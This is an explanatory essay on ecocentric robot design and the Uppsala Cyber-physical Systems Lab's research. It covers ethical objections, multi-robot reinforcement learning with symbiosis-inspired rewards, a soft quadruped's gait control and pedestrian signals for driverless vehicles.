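The weight λ is the number of extra minutes the company will accept to spare one hedgehog. The park scores 10 + 2λ and the road scores 14, so the planner takes the road whenever λ is greater than 2. If the company thinks hedgehogs don't matter, λ is zero and the robots go through the park.

A company could also set λ at 3 because local residents are fond of hedgehogs. Its robots would then behave exactly like those of a company that values hedgehogs for their own sake. Their behaviour would differ only if the residents lost interest, because the first company would then have no reason to keep the weight above zero. A machine can therefore behave ecocentrically without anyone settling the philosophical question, but the protection is less secure when it depends on what residents like.

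COTSbot is an underwater drone that recognises crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef and kills them by injection. In *Bio-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Stellinga, Korenhof and Blok cite it as an example of a machine that intervenes on behalf of nature. Someone who values every living thing equally would find it hard to accept, because its job is to kill animals. Someone who values the reef as a whole could approve of it, and so could a hotel owner who depends on diving tourists.

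Gürdür Broo moved from the term "human-centered" to "ecocentric", but the two partly concern different questions. In engineering, human-centred design usually means starting from people's needs instead of from what the technology can do. A designer can follow this method while also believing that a forest has value of its own. Gürdür Broo has continued to use both ideas. In her summary of the 2025 workshop paper, she wrote that researchers should keep "sustainability and human values at the centre" of innovation. Later that year, Uppsala University reported in a profile that she believes today's technology design may have a decisive effect on the future of life on Earth.

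### Objections from a human-centred ethics

Some environmental thinkers believe that rejecting anthropocentrism is a mistake. In *The Inhuman Condition*, Palmblad (2026) defends an "ecological anthropocentrism" in which moral concern begins with humans and extends to everything they depend on. Several of the essay's arguments apply to the position of Gürdür Broo and her co-authors, although it is about environmental ethics in general and is not a reply to them.

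Palmblad argues that people can only see the world from a human point of view, because they think with human brains and perceive with human senses. This applies to engineers and to whoever has to choose λ at the delivery company. But it doesn't follow that only human interests should count in that choice, since a person can still understand that being run over is bad for a hedgehog.

His argument about persuasion is stronger. He writes that asking people to stop putting themselves at the centre has not convinced most of them, and that environmentalists have alienated poorer Americans by treating nature as separate from the places where people live. He thinks it would work better to explain that healthy ecosystems are in everyone's interest. An engineer can change a route planner without first persuading the public, so the problem is less serious in machine design than in politics. But customers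 still have to accept the slower deliveries, and they can switch to a competitor.

Palmblad also objects that blaming humanity as a whole hides the fact that environmental damage falls hardest on the poor. A badly designed ecocentric machine could make this worse. If the planner protects every park, the delivery robots may all end up on the streets of a district that has no parks. Gürdür Broo's broader approach offers an answer. She told McGovan that sustainability has economic and social dimensions as well as an environmental one, so the planner would need another weight for the disturbance to residents. According to Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 106* (2025), the notice for a podcast in which she discussed the future of robotics, she also "actively works on improving inequalities regardless of their nature".

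Another worry is that a machine that weighs ecosystems against people might favor the ecosystems. This matters little for a robot that can only choose between two streets, but far more for a system that controls a city's water supply during a drought, when leaving water in the river for fish means less for households. Designers of such a system would need to set firm limits on what it could sacrifice and give people the authority to overrule it.

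The best reply to all these objections is that human interests have not reliably protected nature. Stellinga and colleagues argue that humans caused the climate crisis and the loss of species by consistently putting their own needs first, and that human-centred AI risks repeating the pattern. They point out that mining lithium for batteries uses huge amounts of water and irreversibly damages local ecosystems. A designer who considers only the users of a delivery robot may overlook the damage done by mining materials for its battery.

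Palmblad could answer that polluted water also harms people, so a truly human-centred designer would consider it. The two sides would probably recommend the same design in most cases. They disagree about species that no one needs or likes, such as Sætra's midges and ticks, and about harm that people have not yet noticed. Palmblad himself mentions that doctors long failed to understand yellow fever because they assumed that only humans could catch it.

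The disagreement would affect what the delivery company's robots record before where they drive. An ecocentric company would have to count the beetles in the park and then get ecologists' help to decide how much weight to give them, while a company that answers only to its customers would have no reason to count them until a customer complained. Sætra acknowledges that it is hard to determine what is good for beings that can't tell anyone.

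## The Cyber-physical Systems Lab at Uppsala

An ecocentric machine would take account of the living things around it. At her Uppsala lab, Gürdür Broo also studies teams of robots that copy the way organisms live together.

The Cyber-physical Systems Lab has six research themes: sustainability and resilience, interoperability, managing complexity, cooperation between machines, the three mindsets, and applications in areas such as transport and healthcare. The lab's website lists a director, two postdoctoral researchers, three PhD candidates and a research assistant, and 5 to 10 master's students join each year.

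Xuezhi Niu, a PhD student with degrees in mechatronics, is first author on the lab's two studies of symbiosis between robots. Natalia Calvo Barajas, a postdoctoral researcher with a background in robotics engineering, works on fair and transparent algorithms. Ronald Cumbal studies how people talk with robots and also belongs to Uppsala's Social Robotics Lab. Alexandros Rouchitsas, an engineering psychologist, worked on the three-mindsets workshop.

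Public information about the lab's funding is incomplete. SymAware, a European Innovation Council project within the EU's Horizon Europe programme, supported two studies on how driverless vehicles can signal to pedestrians. The slides for the symbiosis studies don't list a funder. Lab members presented the second pedestrian study in Barcelona in April 2026. The lab's b2match entry lists AI, manufacturing and robotics among its fields.

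### Why the lab mixes its robots

The lab has precise robotic arms, mobile platforms with smaller arms, robot cars and a four-legged robot called Loke. Gürdür Broo explained this variety in her 2025 UppTalk conversation with Anneli Björkman. According to the lab's *Our Lab Director Featured in UppTalk*, she had visited the marine research stations at Kristineberg, on Sweden's west coast, and Askö, in the Baltic. She noticed that a variety of species, sizes and abilities made the thriving ecosystems there resilient and efficient, and she expects variety to do the same for robot teams. The lab therefore studies when different robots should collaborate, how they should communicate and which algorithms would let them pursue a common goal.

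The comparison with an ecosystem works well for jobs with varied parts. After an earthquake, a four-legged robot could climb over rubble to look for survivors while a wheeled one carried heavy equipment along the road. The comparison is less convincing as a general rule, because an ecosystem has no designer, budget or common goal, and its members often prey on one another. A company with four kinds of robots also has to stock four sets of spare parts and get four kinds of software to exchange data, which is the same interoperability problem. A warehouse that moves only identical boxes may do better with identical robots.

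The lab's robots learn to work together mainly in simulation. Programmers set rewards and penalties, and an algorithm gradually favours the actions that have earned more reward. This method is called reinforcement learning, or multi-agent reinforcement learning when there are several learners. A simulation can train thousands of robots at once, and the lab can then transfer what they have learned to physical machines.

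Learning in a team is harder for a robot than learning alone because the other robots are changing their behaviour too, so an action that worked in one round may fail in the next. When the team does well, it is also hard to tell which robot's actions were responsible.

### Two robots and two chargers

Niu, Calvo Barajas and Gürdür Broo asked in *Enabling Symbiosis in Multi-Robot Systems via MARL* (ICPS 2025) whether warehouse robots would coordinate better if they learned with information about each other's batteries. They took the idea from mycorrhizal networks, fungal threads that connect tree roots and can carry resources between them. Ecologists disagree about how much trees gain from these networks, but the algorithm doesn't depend on the answer.

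The simulated floor measures 60 metres by 60 metres and has one loading station, three unloading stations, two chargers and some obstacles. Two robots repeatedly collect and deliver packages. A full battery lasts about 180 minutes. Separate software plans the routes and steers, so the learned part only chooses whether to continue working, recharge at the first charger or recharge at the second.

Even with so few choices, the robots can get in each other's way. Both may run low on power at the same time and head for the same charger, or one may make most of the deliveries while the other saves its battery.

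The slides for the conference talk, *Enabling Symbiosis in Multi-Robot Systems through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), give the rewards. Each robot has a local reward:

local reward = ε₁p − ε₂e^(20(0.1 − b))

Here p measures the robot's deliveries, b is its battery level as a fraction, and ε₁ and ε₂ are weights. The second term penalizes the robot only when the battery is below 10%. The penalty grows as the battery drains, and is about 7.4 times as large for an empty battery as for one just under the threshold.

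A global reward deducts 10 points when the robots conflict over a charger and is also meant to favour an even split of the work. The formula on the slides seems to contain a mistake, because it averages the robots' differences from the team mean, which always add up to zero. The balance term would then have no effect, so the program presumably used squared or absolute differences.

Each robot has a neural network that estimates a value, Q, for each action. Q is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes that action now and chooses well afterwards. The network's inputs are the share of packages delivered, the robot's current battery level and its previous one. During training, the researchers add the other robot's battery level. They then define the value for the team as a sum:

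Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂

After each step, the algorithm compares this team value with the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the new situation, then adjusts both networks to reduce the difference. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution, because the robots learn from a shared result but each acts on its own observations after training.

Because the team value is the sum of the robots' individual values, each robot can choose its action separately. Suppose robot 1's three actions have values 8, 5 and 3, and robot 2's have values 4, 7 and 6. If each robot picks its highest-valued action, the team value is 8 + 7 = 15, the highest possible. Ten robots with three actions each would have 59,049 possible combinations (3¹⁰) but only 30 individual values to compare.

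However, a sum can't directly represent a clash. Charger 1 may be valuable to either robot alone and nearly worthless if both arrive together, but in a sum its value to robot 1 doesn't depend on what robot 2 chooses at that moment. The shared battery level partly makes up for this, because if robot 2 is down to 8%, robot 1 can learn that a charger will probably be busy soon.

Niu and colleagues write that the robots share battery levels only in training. This leaves it unclear how the robots work afterwards, because a network trained with the partner's battery level as an input still needs a value for that input when it runs. Their equations include a second version of each network that uses only the robot's own readings, and the finished system may use this version to make decisions.

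### What the warehouse robots gained

The researchers compared their method with the same kind of learning without shared battery levels, and with static recharging, which sent a robot to charge whenever its battery fell to a fixed threshold. In jobs of 200 to 500 packages, the new method cut completion time by an average of 10.7%.

The second result, an improvement of 13.81%, is harder to interpret because its description varies. In its summary, the lab describes it once as a better balance of workload and energy and once as a lower variance in tasks and energy. Niu and colleagues call it "resource utilization" early in their slides and energy balance at the end. Balance and utilisation are different measures, since two robots can be perfectly balanced while both stand idle for half the day.

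This most likely means that the two robots ended up with more equal shares of the work and energy use. If 13.81% is literally the fall in variance, the gap between the two robots narrowed by only about 7%, because variance is calculated from squared differences. Robots that had split 100 packages 60 to 40 would now split them roughly 59 to 41.

Niu and colleagues ran these experiments in simulation, with two robots and one floor plan. They randomised the chargers in each training run so that the robots couldn't rely on one arrangement, but real warehouses also have ageing batteries, slipping wheels and people in the way. With 20 robots and two chargers, sharing battery levels might help more because the competition would be fiercer, or less because each robot would have 19 other levels to interpret. The researchers plan to try larger and more varied fleets and to compare their method with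 others, including QMIX, which can combine the robots' values more flexibly than a sum does.

*Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems*, a survey by Karam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), defines coordination as robots exchanging information to plan actions that depend on one another. Under its definition of collaboration, robots must also combine their abilities to do something none of them could do alone, so greater efficiency by itself isn't enough. By these definitions, the warehouse study demonstrates at most coordination, because either robot could deliver every package given enough time. Both robots also do the same job with the same three actions, so the study can't show whether mixed teams do better than uniform ones.

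### Rewarding a robot for helping

In a companion study, Niu and Gürdür Broo (2025), in *Investigating Symbiosis in Robotic Ecosystems (ICRAS 2025)*, changed the reward itself. A robot i receives

R_i = αP_i + βΣΔP(a_i, a_j)

P_i is the robot's own performance at its task. ΔP(a_i, a_j) is the effect of its action on the performance of a partner j, and the formula adds up these effects over all partners. The weights α and β determine how much each part counts.

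The signs of the effects define three relations, with names from biology. The slides illustrate them with a robotic arm on a wheeled base:

- In mutualism, each partner's action helps the other. The base moves to where the arm can reach the object, and the arm helps the base with the task.
- In commensalism, one partner's action helps the other, whose own action has no effect in return. The base might reuse a path that the arm has already worked out for itself.
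- In parasitism, one partner benefits while its action harms the other. The arm might move so aggressively that it makes the base unstable.

As an invented example of how the reward can change a robot's behaviour, let α = 1 and β = 0.5. A robot that keeps a charger to itself scores 10 for its own performance and adds nothing to its partner's score, so its reward is 10. If it yields the charger, its own score falls to 9 but its partner's rises by 4. Its reward is then 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 11, so it learns to yield.

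With β below 0.25, the robot would keep the charger. If it lost 3 points by yielding instead of 1, it would keep the charger even at β = 0.5, because its reward for yielding would be only 7 + 2 = 9. Yielding would still gain the pair a point overall. Choosing β therefore means deciding how much of its own performance a robot should give up for others.

Niu and Gürdür Broo stress the difference between mutualism and altruism. In the example, a single act of yielding is closer to altruism, since the robot that yields performs worse. The relation becomes mutualism only if the partner helps in return, perhaps by leaving the charger free next time. The formula also rewards one-sided help, so it doesn't guarantee mutualism.

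The slides *Investigating Symbiosis in Robotic Ecosystems* (2025) report three tests in a simulator that ran 512 copies of a task at once. In the simplest, a cart balanced a double pendulum. In another, two robotic hands, each with 20 joint commands, passed an object between them. The last used an arm on a wheeled base. The researchers repeated the training with five random starting points and compared the results with those from training with ordinary rewards.

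The new reward brought minimal gains on the cart, although learning was more stable. Learning on the two harder tasks was smoother and faster, and it varied less between runs. Niu and Gürdür Broo give no percentages for these improvements in the text of the slides. They conclude that the benefits grow as a task requires more coordination. The results fit that conclusion, but three tasks are limited evidence of a trend.

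The gains might also have a simpler explanation, since extra hints of any kind might have sped up learning. In these tests, ΔP was a bonus that the researchers wrote by hand for each task, not a measurement of how much one partner had helped the other. One hand earned a bonus for releasing the object successfully, and the other for catching it without a drop. These bonuses gave the algorithm information about what a good pass looks like. A fairer baseline would receive equally detailed hints about only each robot's own part of the task.

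Two of the three tests also involved parts of a single machine, a cart and its pendulum in one test and a base and its arm in the other. The passing task is the best evidence of cooperation between separate robots, and it would count as collaboration under Karam and colleagues' definition because one hand can't do it alone.

Researchers outside Uppsala have also taken this approach. Alexander Nguyen and Magnus Egerstedt, two of Karam's co-authors, published work on mutualism between different kinds of agents in 2023, and Niu and Gürdür Broo cite it. The Uppsala lab's GitHub page includes a master's project that uses large language models to adapt how different robots share information.

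### A soft robot and signals for pedestrians

Gürdür Broo has also worked with Niu on a single robot. In *Optimal Gait Control for a Tendon-driven Soft Quadruped Robot*, Niu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained SoftQ, a four-legged robot with soft legs, to walk. Three motors pull cables in each leg, so the controller had to set 12 motor commands at every step, and many combinations would not produce a sensible stride. The researchers restricted the robot to a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together. The controller then had to set only four numbers, how far each pair of legs bends and how much it shortens, which a geometric formula converts into the 12 motor commands.

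The existing simulation took about 30 seconds to compute one second of walking, so the researchers trained the controller on a faster neural network that imitated the simulation, then refined the controller on the original. This cut average training time from 22.6 hours to 10.5. In simulation, the robot used about 68 joules to move each kilogram one metre, compared with 81 for a trot designed by experts and 501 for an earlier learning method.

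The real robot walked at about 0.15 metres per second, three times as fast as with the earlier method but well below the simulated average of 0.26. A similar drop is possible for the warehouse robots, whose results come only from simulation. The project began at KTH, where Niu took his master's degree. Niu, Tan and Feng (2024) described the method in an earlier version of the paper, and Gürdür Broo became a co-author on the conference version.

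The pedestrian studies are about how machines and people cooperate. A driverless car can't nod to someone waiting at a crossing as a human driver can, so it needs another signal. For *Crowdsourcing eHMI Designs* (2025), Cumbal, Gürdür Broo and Castellano asked 29 people in a pilot and 50 in the main study to rank possible signals and sketch their own. Participants most wanted to know whether the car had noticed them and what it would do next. They ranked lights and symbols highest and human-like features, such as eyes, lowest. Many sketches used familiar traffic conventions, including green for safe and a zebra crossing projected onto the road.

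In *A Collaborative Crowdsourcing Method for Designing External Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Cumbal, Göransson and colleagues had 67 people build on one another's sketches over four rounds, with an expert commenting between rounds. Two participants proposed a robot driver that would get out of the bus to reassure pedestrians. The researchers then made videos of an approaching driverless bus and asked 131 other people to press a key when they felt safe to cross, keeping the data from 118 of them.

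The most popular ideas from the sketches were a green light band, a pedestrian icon and a projected zebra crossing. People responded sooner to this combination than to a benchmark with moving "eyes" and a blue-green light band. The difference in response time was only about 0.23 standard deviations, but people rated the popular design 1.23 standard deviations higher. A third design with more unusual features also got better ratings than the benchmark, but its response times were not significantly different.

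A quick decision to cross is good only if the bus stops, and it stopped in every video. The test therefore couldn't measure whether a reassuring signal would lead people to trust a bus that was about to hit them. A better test would include some videos in which the bus showed the signal and then failed to brake.

### Would the ecosystem benefit?

Uppsala University describes Gürdür Broo's nature-inspired robotic systems as efficient and sustainable. Copying an ecosystem might make a machine more efficient without making it better for ecosystems. An algorithm modelled on ants might plan routes equally well for robots that plant trees and robots that cut them down. A machine's effect on living things depends on what it does, what it is made of and how much energy it uses.

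None of the rewards in the warehouse study measures total electricity use, and a better energy balance between the robots doesn't necessarily reduce it. If one robot uses 6 units and the other uses 4, raising the second to 6 would balance them perfectly but increase the total from 10 to 12. The shorter completion time could save electricity if the robots draw power throughout a job, but the warehouse might use the spare time to move more packages, which is the rebound effect again.

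To find out, researchers would have to measure the electricity drawn at the chargers for the same number of packages under each method, then track total use in a working warehouse for at least a year. They would also need to include the energy used for training and the materials in the robots and batteries. A more even split of work might make the batteries last longer, which would reduce mining. Energy figures wouldn't show the effects on wildlife, so ecologists would have to count plants and animals around the warehouse and near the mines before and after the change, and at similar sites where nothing had changed.

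BeachBot, a master's project that the Cyber-physical Systems Lab advertised for 2025, has a more direct environmental purpose. The planned robot would use computer vision to find litter on a beach and a robotic arm to pick it up. It could help an ecosystem without imitating one. Evaluating it would require weighing the litter and, with more difficulty, checking whether the robot disturbed nesting birds or removed seaweed that small animals feed on.
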